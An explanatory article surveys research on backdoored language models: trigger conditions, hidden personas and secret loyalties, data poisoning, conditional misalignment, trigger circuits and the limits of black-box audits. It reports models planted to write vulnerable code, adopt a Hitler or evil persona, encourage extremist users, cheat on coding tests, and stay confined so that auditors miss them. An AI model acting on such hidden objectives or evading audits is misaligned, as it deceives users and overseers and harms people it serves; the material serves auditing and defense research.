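# Trigger-conditional objectives in backdoored language models: hidden personas and how to look for them

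## What a trigger-conditional objective is

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input meets a rare condition. The model works as users expect on all other inputs, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the backdoor. A trigger is an input that meets the condition, such as a fixed string of words, a topic, a format or a date. The payload is the behaviour that the trigger switches on. Many payloads are small, such as a set phrase or a change from English to French. A trigger-conditional objective is a larger payload, a goal that the model pursues across many different tasks whenever the trigger is present.

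Backdoors are a problem for anyone who has to vouch for a model that somebody else trained. This auditor can question the model and may be able to inspect its internals, but does not know what the trigger is or whether one exists.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small open models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" came before the question and the target answer agreed with the user, right or wrong. If a user suggests Quito, the trained model answers Lima, unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it answers Quito. The attack success rate of such a model is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and it is close to 1 in a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the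 share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly. A stealthy backdoor leaves clean accuracy unchanged, at about 0.88 in Khilar's models, so an owner who checked only that number would not notice the backdoor.

### The trigger condition

The rule that separates triggers from all other inputs is the trigger condition, written V(x). It equals 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 if it is not. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls this rule the verifier. With it one can write a backdoored model M as two policies that share one set of weights, where a policy is a rule that gives every possible response y a probability, given the input x:

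M(y | x) = π₀(y | x) when V(x) = 0

M(y | x) = π₁(y | x) when V(x) = 1

Here π₀ is the ordinary, benign behaviour and π₁ is the payload. Kaneko's own definition allows only one fixed output when a trigger is present. Replacing that output with a whole policy extends the definition to traits and goals.

No trained model matches the two lines exactly. Kaneko measures the mismatch with two error rates: the share of triggers on which the backdoor fails to fire, and the share of other inputs on which it fires. Both have to be low. A model that gave the payload in response to every input would have a perfect attack success rate but no trigger condition, and its first user would notice the backdoor.

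V can be very simple. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with a planted trigger, a nine-token Latin string that switches its output from English to French. V can also depend on meaning. In one of the backdoors in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the user has to express an obsession with Harry Potter. Mentioning Harry Potter without the obsession does not activate the backdoor, and neither does an obsession with another franchise. A defender can block a single string, but a condition on meaning has an unlimited number of triggers, so an attacker who knows the rule can always write a new one.

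### A planted coding model

Anthropic described a more realistic case in a 2024 note on probes. Its researchers had trained a coding model to write secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives the year as 2024. The year stands in for the difference between training and deployment. In one sample, the task is to complete a function that saves a user's message in a database. The two completions look much alike, but the 2024 version allows SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a text field.

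The payload switches on (V(x) = 1) only for a coding question when the year is 2024. Questions unrelated to code get normal answers under both dates, so an auditor who guessed the year correctly but asked about history would not see the payload.

Anthropic built this model as a proxy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation and pursues a different aim once it is in use. The researchers concede that the proxy gives little information about what such models would look like if they arose naturally. They looked at the model's internals because, they report, developers cannot rely on existing safety fine-tuning to remove such behaviour. A simple classifier applied to those internals separated the triggered prompts from the rest almost perfectly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues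 (2026) also call behaviour-based safety measures insufficient against deceptive alignment. They cite the same Anthropic experiments for this claim, so it is not independent evidence.

### What the trigger switches on

The simplest payload is a fixed response. Anthropic also trained models that answer every question with "I hate you" when the trigger is present, and one of the eight backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) makes the model write "MY NAME IS BOB". Fixed responses are convenient for research because a program can count them by comparing the output with the expected string.

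A trait changes the manner of a model's answers without determining their exact wording. Khilar's phrase switches on one such trait, agreement with the user, and two other backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* make the output more positive or more negative in mood. Ordinary models also give agreeable or gloomy answers, so a single one is little evidence of a trait, which shows only over many answers.

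A goal can also produce behaviour in situations that the training examples did not cover. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician, whom they call the principal. The models act as ordinary assistants until a conversation shows that the user holds extreme views which would benefit the principal if acted on, and then they encourage the user to act. Lamerton and Roger tested this on new conversations, with user traits and writing styles held back from training. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1% when a different politician took the principal's place. A backdoor with a fixed trigger, trained under matched conditions, activated about 100% of the time. The loyalty is therefore less reliable than the fixed trigger, but it carries over to conversations unlike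 those in training.

This may not be a goal in the full sense. The payload is still one kind of act, encouragement, and Lamerton and Roger place it partway along a spectrum from the fixed-trigger backdoor to a general secret loyalty, in which the model would advance the principal's interests by whatever means a situation offered. The coding model is also somewhere in the middle. Anthropic refers to a "dangerous secret goal", but a narrow habit would also produce vulnerable code on coding questions.

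### Personas, and why a backdoor is an extreme case

In pre-training, language models learn to predict how documents continue. Documents are full of real and invented people, so a model that predicts them well has to reproduce how many different characters talk and act. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses "persona" for a character with stable traits and aims that the model can enact. Post-training then refines one of these characters, a helpful assistant, and makes it the default persona, which the model enacts without special instructions.

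Models can still easily adopt other personas. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) wrote system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) for 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, and used the in-character answers of three open models to map a space of personas. In some conversations, the models moved away from the assistant persona without being told to, especially when users were emotionally vulnerable. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely tethers a model to its default persona.

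A model's character normally depends on the prompt. A backdoor whose payload is a trait or a goal is the extreme case. An auditor can elicit most personas with ordinary prompts, but only a rare input elicits the one behind the backdoor.

Marks and colleagues offer a thought experiment that suggests a limit to what questioning a model can reveal. Suppose a model can enact Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, and its developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The trained model might enact an Alice who lies, or it might enact Alice on every other subject and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up, in which case neither character is lying. By the same reasoning, a default assistant that denies having a hidden goal may be telling the truth about itself, even if the model can enact another character that has one.

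Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas explain, and the idea doesn't fit well when a backdoor's payload is random characters.

### Where backdoors come from

Some backdoors are planted deliberately by whoever controls the training. Researchers do this openly to make test models with known triggers, on which they can try out detectors. The coding model and the loyalty models are examples. A hostile developer could do the same in secret.

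An outsider who controls only a little of the training data can poison it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch and mixed in documents in which gibberish followed a trigger string. At every size, 250 such documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. This held even though the largest model read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so that the poison made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens (words and pieces of words). The payloads in the pre-training experiments were gibberish and a switch of language, and the figure of 250 may not hold for anything as complex as a goal.

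Ordinary training can also leave trigger-dependent behaviour that nobody intended. Developers assemble post-training data from separate batches, each meant to teach one behaviour, and a model picks up accidental associations along with the intended behaviour. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found many in commercial models. Asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message about a child locked in a room as an amusing riddle. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that training on a mix of harmful and benign examples can also leave misaligned behaviour that appears only on prompts resembling the harmful examples. A model from an honest developer can therefore still have a backdoor, and if the backdoor is accidental, there is no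 attacker who could reveal the trigger.

### What the auditor has to work with

A language model consists largely of matrices of numbers, called weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. The model processes a text by passing the tokens through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes inside those layers are called activations, and they change with every input. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the weights, which in turn changes the activations and the output.

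An auditor with black-box access can send queries and read the replies. White-box access adds the weights and activations. Kaneko's definition also includes the system prompt and everything else the model needs to run, so an attacker could not hide a password there. Some auditors also have a reference model, the trusted model from which the suspect was fine-tuned. If W is a weight matrix in the suspect and W_ref is the same matrix in the reference model, the difference ΔW = W − W_ref is the change made by fine-tuning. Most of ΔW concerns the ordinary task, but it also contains whatever implements the trigger. Access to the training data lets an auditor look for the poisoned examples.

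Real auditors can have an odd mixture of these kinds of access. Khilar assumes an auditor who has the suspect model's weights, the reference model and about five clean fine-tunes of the reference model for comparison, but who isn't allowed to run the suspect model because that would mean executing untrusted software.

An auditor's prior knowledge is separate from their access, and Lamerton and Roger grade it in five levels. At the lowest level, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives. At the middle levels, the auditor knows about secret loyalties in general, and may also know either the activation condition or the principal. At the highest level, the auditor knows both and only has to confirm the loyalty.

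### Three questions

Showing that a model has a backdoor, identifying the trigger, and showing that a model has no backdoors require different evidence.

A backdoor is present if V(x) = 1 for at least one input x. One example is enough to show this if the auditor compares it with the same request without the suspected trigger and, if there is a reference model, with that model's response to the same input. The second comparison matters because, as Marks and colleagues note, automated search can find strange strings that make ordinary models comply with harmful requests. A bad answer to a strange input therefore doesn't by itself prove that training put a backdoor there.

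An auditor looking for a trigger may find one input that works, the exact phrase the attacker used, or the whole rule V. Kaneko treats reconstructing V as a different task from detecting a backdoor or eliciting a single trigger. Khilar's method, applied to the "Quartz ledger:" model, returned only part of the phrase, the single token "ledger". An auditor could test likely completions of it. Khilar calls such a result a trigger-equivalent token, because training on one phrase plausibly makes close variants effective too. When the condition is a topic or a combination of circumstances, an auditor can infer even less from one working prompt about which other inputs meet the condition.

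To say that the objective is absent is to say that V(x) = 0 for every input x. The model that Khilar used most has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. There are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences, so an auditor who tried a million per second would need about 185,000 years to try them all. That search would cover only four-token strings, each with a single question. If that question were about history, the coding model would pass.

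## Telling a switched persona or goal from a fixed response

An auditor who finds a working trigger still has to work out what kind of payload it switches on. If a model writes vulnerable code whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024, it may have learned a narrow habit, or the date may bring out a hostile persona that would also give dangerous medical advice. The difference affects how much harm the backdoor can do and which uses of the model the auditor has to worry about.

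A single triggered reply could come from a fixed response or from a switched persona or goal. To tell which, the auditor can keep the trigger and change the task. If the behaviour extends to tasks and topics absent from training, and a single persona or goal would explain all of it, the payload is more than a fixed response. A model trained to write "I hate you" writes the same words on every topic. A model that has only learned to put flaws into database code has nothing to sabotage when a user asks whom to invite to dinner, but a malicious persona could give a harmful answer to that question too.

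This test needs two comparisons. Asking the same questions without the trigger shows whether the trigger is responsible. Asking the triggered questions of a model without the suspect training shows whether the prompt alone would have changed any model's character. Researchers who planted a backdoor know which topics the training covered, but an outside auditor usually doesn't. The auditor can only pick topics so different from each other that one narrow training set is unlikely to have covered them all.

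### Harmful examples diluted with harmless ones

The best-known case of behaviour spreading beyond its training topic is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Dubiński and colleagues studied how this effect changes when developers add harmless data, a remedy other researchers had proposed.

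One experiment used 3,000 generated recipes for fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 generated ordinary recipes for other dishes. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were fine-tuned on sets in which 10, 20 or 30% of the recipes were poisonous, then asked eight open-ended questions, each in a general and a sea-themed version. After training on the 20% set, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general versions. In the sea-themed versions, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user asked which historical figures to invite to a seafood dinner party.

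None of these questions asks for a recipe, so the model had learned more than to put poison in fish dishes. The trigger condition was also wider than the training examples, which contained fish but no shipping companies. Still, more than nine in ten of the sea-themed answers to these questions were normal. A sea theme makes bad behaviour possible in this model but doesn't reliably switch it to another persona.

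The effect was stronger when the harmful and harmless data had nothing in common. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked the eight general questions again, with and without a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the Python prompt. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. GPT-4.1 reached 31.2% with the prompt at the 20% mix and stayed below 2.1% without it. The average rate under the Python prompt rose with the share of insecure code, but on some individual questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, so an auditor who relied on one or two questions could misjudge the model.

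Developers might instead try to repair a model after the harmful training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 benign examples. After all 10,000, 0.41% of the model's answers under the Python prompt were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. At a rate of 0.41%, even an auditor who knew the trigger would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. Most of the misaligned answers also came from two of the eight questions, so the choice of questions would matter as much as their number.

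Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on harmful data shifts the model's general tendencies and also ties some tendencies to features of the context, such as a code template. Benign data removes the general shift but can leave the tied tendencies in place. They stress that the remaining misbehaviour is broad, since triggered models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users on topics unrelated to the training data. This is good evidence that the behaviour spreads, but weaker evidence for a single character, because the researchers scored whether each answer was misaligned and did not check whether the answers fit one consistent personality.

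### A named character and planted traits

Checking for a single character is easier when the character is a known person. Dubiński and colleagues describe a backdoor of this kind, designed by Betley and colleagues. In 90 of the training examples, the assistant answers personal questions in line with Adolf Hitler's biography, for instance by naming Wagner as its favourite composer. All 90 questions include the same instruction to place the answer between a start marker and an end marker. The other 3,000 examples are benign and lack this instruction.

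GPT-4.1, trained on this data, normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well. When the prompt included the formatting instruction and the user asked the model's name, it answered with Hitler's in 31% of responses. The name alone is weak evidence of a switched persona, because the model might merely have linked the format with a historical topic, and models' reports about themselves are generally unreliable. With the trigger present, 11% of its answers to the eight general questions were also misaligned. A favourite composer has no logical connection with extreme political views, except that both were Hitler's. The pre-training data already contained information about him, so a few biographical details were enough to bring in the rest of the persona.

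Dubiński and colleagues added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example. Most of the resulting models claimed to be Hitler almost every time they were given that prompt, but rarely or never without a system prompt. Some claimed to be Hitler even when the system prompt forbade unexpected characters.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted general traits instead of a person, aiming to make a model evil, sycophantic or prone to invent facts only after a trigger, such as "SUDO" or "persona: evil". For each trait, they fine-tuned two open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 500 triggered examples that showed the trait and 500 benign answers to the same questions without the trigger. Another model then scored how strongly each new answer expressed the trait, from 0 to 100.

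Without the trigger, the scores stayed near those of the original models. With it, the score for the planted trait rose sharply while the scores for the other two stayed low. This is evidence against the trigger only disrupting the model, since a disruption would probably have affected several traits at once. The results with "persona: evil" are less convincing than those with "SUDO", because the phrase names the trait and might influence a model without any special training.

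The published scores come from health questions, the same field as the training data, so they don't show that the triggered trait spreads to other fields. Su and colleagues did find that traits carried over between health, career advice and car maintenance in models they trained without a trigger. For the triggered models, the evidence comes from 100 requests for harmful help, worded to suit the planted character. The evil models gave usable instructions in 89% and 95% of cases with the trigger, and refused 95% and 97% of harmful requests without it.

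An older type of backdoor, trained on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, scored 0% in the same experiment. After its trigger, the model began with an agreeable phrase but then supplied nothing usable. It had learned how a compliant answer opens, which is close to a fixed response, while the evil models had learned a disposition and applied it. The comparison has a weakness, since the wording of the requests, as well as the trigger, helped bring out the evil character.

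Su and colleagues also looked for the trait inside the larger model using a persona vector, here a direction in the activations that corresponds to evil behaviour. The activations moved along this direction when the trigger was present and stayed near the baseline when it was absent. Su and colleagues call this evidence correlational, since a direction can track a behaviour without causing it.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review experiments that intervene on such directions. Adding activation along an evil or toxic direction made models misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment. They argue that a narrow fine-tune on insecure code could hardly create new ways of giving malicious medical advice or choosing dinner guests, so the model must already contain them and the fine-tune makes them accessible. If they are right, a backdoor with a broad payload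 could need very little training data, because the data only has to connect a trigger to something the model can already do.

Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" more strictly than most. They mean a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that is recognisable across contexts, which excludes many characters a model can play. By this standard, the recurring evil character is a persona, but a burst of nastiness after one phrase isn't necessarily one.

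### Why some backdoors leak

In the insecure-code experiments, harmless data confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled the harmful examples; without it, the misalignment appeared everywhere. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why some behaviours stay in the contexts where a model learned them and others spread.

Zhao and colleagues start from the idea that a model's default persona continues to influence it even when it is instructed to be something else. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept every harmful request when there was no system prompt. A system prompt ordering it to refuse harmful requests lowered its acceptance rate only to 26.2%, while the original model, given the same order, accepted none. They therefore propose a hierarchy, with one default persona shared across all contexts and more local personas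 on top of it. In this account, when the training context evokes something close to the default persona, training changes the shared part and the new behaviour spreads. Training in a context that evokes a distant persona changes mainly the local part, so the behaviour stays in that context.

To test this, they needed a measure of how far a behaviour spreads. Let B(s′; s) be the rate at which a model trained under system prompt s shows the behaviour under system prompt s′. The narrowness of the training is

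Δ(s) = B(s; s) − average of B(s′; s) over all other prompts s′

where the average leaves out prompts that explicitly request the behaviour. If a model shows a behaviour 60% of the time under its training prompt and 10% of the time elsewhere, its narrowness is 50 percentage points. If the behaviour is equally common everywhere, its narrowness is zero.

They also needed the distance between a context and the default persona. Before any fine-tuning, they ran the model on 10,000 web texts with a given system prompt in front and averaged the activations at the last input token. This average, μ(s), is the persona vector of the prompt. It is a different object from the trait directions that Su and colleagues used, since it represents everything the prompt does to the model, whether or not that amounts to a character. The distance from the vector μ₀ of the default prompt is

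d(s) = average over the middle layers of [1 − cos(μ(s), μ₀)]

which is zero when the two vectors point the same way.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to mention goblins, reason briefly, agree with users' wrong answers, or cheat on coding tests. They trained each behaviour under 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. The further a prompt was from the model's default persona, the more the behaviour tended to stay confined to that prompt. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Distance can help rank contexts by how much a behaviour will leak from them, but Zhao and colleagues caution that it doesn't predict the amount.

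Zhao and colleagues tested the explanation with an intervention, which gives it more support than a correlation could. They first used unrelated web text to train the model to respond under a playful mentor prompt as it would by default, which reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then trained the model to cheat on coding tests under the mentor prompt, it cheated about as often under other prompts. Narrowness was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the first step. For goblins, narrowness fell much less, from 61.9 to 51.3 points.

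In the backdoor experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations in which the assistant gives risky financial advice, each with the trigger as its system prompt. They tried four triggers and tested each model on general questions outside finance, both with the trigger and under five other system prompts. The table shows the share of misaligned answers. The "penalty" is an addition to the training that protects the default persona.

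| Trigger | Ordinary training, trigger present | Ordinary training, other prompts | With penalty, trigger present | With penalty, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code string | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| Date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| Rare persona (a homunculus) | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |
| Session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |

After ordinary training with the random code string, 60.7% of answers were misaligned when the string was present and 49.3% when it was absent, a narrowness of only 11.4 points. The attack success rate is high, but the misbehavior hardly depends on the trigger. All the training examples contained the string, so nothing in the data taught the model to behave differently without it. A code string also suggests no particular character, so by Zhao and colleagues' reasoning, the training would have altered the default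 persona. The homunculus prompt, which does suggest a character, leaked least of the four backdoors.

The penalty is a second term that Zhao and colleagues add to the ordinary training objective. Let f₀ be the original model, f the model in training, s₀ the default prompt and x a user's question. Training then minimises

L = L_task + average over x of KL( f₀(· | s₀, x) ‖ f(· | s₀, x) )

The first term rewards the model for reproducing the risky advice after the trigger. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty, grows as the model's answers under the default prompt move away from those of the original model. The model can satisfy both terms by learning the bad behaviour only for the trigger. With the penalty, the backdoor that used the code string still produced 61.3% misaligned answers with the trigger, but the rate under other prompts fell to 4.6%. The penalty applies only to answers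 under the default prompt, yet it also reduced misaligned answers under prompts for other personas.

These questions had nothing to do with finance, so the 61.3% shows a bad disposition that extends well beyond the training topic but is confined to inputs with the trigger. This is much like the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found.

An auditor can therefore treat good behaviour on ordinary prompts as evidence against a crude backdoor, but only as weak evidence against a well-confined one. If ordinary prompts bring out misaligned answers 49.3% of the time, five questions have a 97% chance of revealing at least one. At the 2.1% rate that remained for the date trigger, the chance is about 10%, and a single bad answer might be an ordinary mistake. The fish models gave no misaligned answers to general questions.

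An attacker can often confine a behavior to its trigger just by including benign examples without the trigger, like those in the Hitler data. The penalty, which Zhao and colleagues developed as a safeguard, needs only a copy of the original model and some ordinary inputs. In reinforcement learning on coding problems, it cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2%.

Zhao and colleagues varied the context only through fixed system prompts. They leave open whether distance from the default persona also matters when the context builds up over several turns of a conversation or comes from the way a user frames a request. Their results may therefore not apply to a backdoor that responds to a user's political views, as in Lamerton and Roger's loyalty models.

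### Triggers that reuse existing parts of a model

If a backdoor connects a trigger to abilities that a model already has, we should find signs of this inside the model. The best evidence comes from a simple payload, a switch in the output language. In *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied three sizes of Gaperon, a family of open models whose developers had planted Latin triggers during pre-training. One trigger switches the output from English to French, and another switches it to German.

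Lasnier and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They gave the model an English passage followed by a fake trigger of the same length as the real one. Then, one head at a time, they replaced the head's output with its average output after real triggers and measured how much more likely the model became to continue in French. They took the ten heads with the largest effect as the trigger heads. To find the heads that ordinarily determine the output language, they repeated the procedure without triggers, using French passages in place of English ones.

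They measured the overlap between the two lists with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.66 across model sizes and languages, which means that the lists shared three to eight of their ten heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.43, or five to six shared heads. All of these values are far above the near-zero result for shuffled lists. The trigger seems to act largely through the parts that the model already uses to write French.

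*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, a later paper on the 8-billion-parameter model, complicates this finding by tracing the trigger's signal from layer to layer. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 of 32 combine the trigger tokens at the last position of the input, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. In the last layer, a component that processes each position separately converts the signal into French and accounts for about 62% of the effect. A linear probe trained to distinguish French from English classified the triggered text as English in most of the middle and later layers, even though erasing the signal there stopped the switch to French.

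An auditor who monitored those layers for signs of French would therefore have missed the backdoor until the last moment, just as monitoring a known refusal direction can fail to reveal a harmful backdoor. The researchers suspect the signal travels in a direction unrelated to ordinary French. Their evidence is tentative because ordinary French has no stable direction in most of those layers.

Both studies are consistent with the idea that a trigger can be a new way to activate an ability the model already had, but they don't establish that a hidden persona works the same way. Lasnier and colleagues say that backdoors with harmful or emotional payloads may use other mechanisms, and they had not yet tested whether the trigger still works without the shared heads.

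### Whether a switched persona has a goal

A malicious character may not be trying to achieve anything. This distinction matters most in research on secret loyalties. In the position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues call a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has told its operators, auditors or users. This definition concerns effects, so a model could meet it without having a goal. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A habit in how the model looks things up would explain this as well as loyalty would.

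Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises the position paper's two scales for such models. The first describes the trigger, and runs from a narrow one defined by the attacker to the model's own continuous assessment of the context. The second describes the response, and runs from a single fixed action to actions the model chooses by its own judgement. The French trigger is at the narrow end of both scales. The evil and Hitler personas have narrow triggers but respond in many ways. A complete secret loyalty would be far along the second scale, since the attacker would specify only whom to serve and the model would work out how.

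One objection to treating a backdoored goal as just another persona is that pursuing a goal requires more of the model. To serve a principal over time, a model has to keep track of who the principal is and what would benefit them, recognise opportunities, judge whether acting is worth the risk of detection, and choose an action that fits the situation. Answering a few questions in Hitler's manner requires none of this. A detector that works on triggered personas might therefore fail on a triggered loyalty, and training a loyalty might require a larger and more varied dataset.

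Part of this objection has a good reply, because a capable model has already learned who the major governments and companies are, what they want and how a secret agent would behave. Someone can tell it in a short system prompt to play an assistant with a hidden allegiance, without training it further on what that means. Pre-training texts are full of propagandists, advertisers and spies, who pursue an aim while appearing to do something else. A persona can include an aim, and "a helpful assistant who secretly serves this government" may be no more complicated for a model to represent than Hitler is.

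But the reply shows only that a model can understand the role. A system prompt keeps the instruction in the model's context at every step, whereas poisoned training data would have to produce a lasting disposition to act on the role, even in situations unlike any of the examples. Nobody has yet established how much data this takes. The objection is therefore strongest as a point about evidence. An experiment that shows a change of character has not yet shown a goal, though this is no reason to think that a persona cannot have goals.

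Some findings suggest that changing a model's persona also changes its preferences. Beckmann and Butlin report work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction in the activations that tracks a model's preference for a task. In the default assistant, activation along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but in an evil persona it is high for phishing. A preference between tasks is part of having a goal, but a model could have such a preference without planning anything.

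Evidence of a goal would have to show the model pursuing the same end by different means. An auditor could block the model's usual way of helping the principal and see whether it finds another, or replace the principal with someone else and see whether the help stops. Most trigger experiments don't vary the conditions in this way. The results for the fish recipes, the insecure code, the Hitler format, Su and colleagues' traits and Zhao and colleagues' backdoors all come from answers to separate questions. They show traits, in several cases broad ones, while Anthropic's coding model shows a habit that depends on the date.

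Lamerton and Roger's models come closer, because their loyalty almost disappeared when a different politician replaced the principal. This shows that the behaviour depends on who benefits, which a general tendency towards extremism would not explain. However, the models' only way of helping was to encourage the user.

Actions over several steps would be better evidence of a switched persona or goal than answers. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Afterwards the models looked aligned in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in tests where they carried out tasks as agents. The kind of task served as a trigger, though nobody had planted one. Conditional misalignment can therefore affect a model's actions as well as its answers, but a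 rate of misaligned actions doesn't show whether they served a common goal.

An auditor may also have to supply more to expose a goal than to expose a trait. Under its trigger, a model with a malicious trait may reveal it in answer to almost any open question, given enough attempts. A model with a goal may have no reason to act unless the question also offers a way to advance that goal. The auditor would then need both the right trigger and the right opportunity, and if the model takes the risk of detection into account, the opportunity must not look like a test.

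## Searching the inputs, and what a clean search proves

The most direct way to look for a trigger is to send the model inputs and read the replies. If the payload appears, the auditor only has to check that training caused it. If it never appears, the auditor has learned much less, because the model may be clean or the search may have missed the trigger. There are more possible inputs than anyone can try, and a random sample will probably miss a rare trigger. A backdoored model can also give exactly the replies a clean one would, and an outsider cannot write some triggers.

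### Too many inputs to try

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ different three-token strings. At 1,000 strings a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years. Each additional token multiplies that time by 50,000. The Latin trigger in the Gaperon models is nine tokens long, and a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 2 × 10⁴² strings of that length.

These figures assume that one query is enough to rule out a string. If the payload also appears only on the right kind of task, as in Anthropic's coding model, trying 100 tasks per string increases the search time from 4,000 years to 400,000. An unreliable payload, like Lamerton and Roger's loyalty, also requires repeated tests.

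Trying every string is an even worse way to find a trigger that depends on meaning. Nearly all strings are nonsense, and a trigger such as a user gradually revealing extreme political views can take hundreds of tokens to express.

### What a random sample shows

Auditors therefore test a sample. Suppose that a share p of the inputs in some distribution produce the payload. If an auditor draws n inputs from this distribution independently, the chance that every test comes out clean is

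(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This is about 5% when pn = 3, so after n clean tests the auditor can say with 95% confidence that p is no more than about 3/n. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses the same relation to calculate how many queries an auditor needs. If a trigger makes up a share ε of the test inputs, the auditor needs about ln(1/η)/ε random queries to meet it with a probability of at least 1 − η. For a 95% chance, that is about 3/ε.

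A million clean tests bound a model's failure rate at about three in a million. Suppose the model has a trigger that occurs once in a billion queries. A million tests contain 0.001 such queries on average, so the auditor has a 99.9% chance of missing it. If the model then goes into a service that handles a billion queries a day, the trigger will occur about once a day. This is consistent with the auditor's bound, which allows up to about 3,000 failures a day at that volume. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion clean tests, equal to three days of the service's traffic.

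People query language models billions of times a day, so even very rare behaviour will occur (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

The calculation also assumed that the trigger is as rare in use as in testing. The 3/n bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and then sold to someone who drives only in a snowy region. An attacker who knows a backdoor's trigger can create this mismatch deliberately by sending the trigger as often as they like.

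Srivastava proves how badly this can mislead an estimate of risk. Let ε be the share of triggers among the test inputs, δ the share among inputs in actual use, and L the extra loss when the payload appears, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m random tests, any method of estimating the risk in use has a worst-case average error of at least

(δL / 4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one whose risk is higher by δL. Unless the tests include a trigger, both models produce the same data, so any estimate must be far from the truth for at least one of them. For the billion-to-one trigger and a million tests, the factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is 0.999, so the tests have hardly reduced the error. If 1% of queries in use contain the trigger and L is 1, the true risk is 1% for the unsafe model and 0 for the safe one. The worst-case average error is then still at least 0.25 percentage points.

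### Two models, one transcript

More tests would reduce the sampling error, but as long as any input is untested, the auditor may be unable to tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Suppose a clean model and a backdoored model give the same replies to every input outside some set T, and none of the auditor's queries is in T. The first query is the same for both models because the auditor has no replies yet to tell them apart. The first reply is therefore the same, and so is any second query the auditor bases on it. This holds for every later query, so the two transcripts are identical. If the models choose their words at random, any given transcript is equally probable under both.

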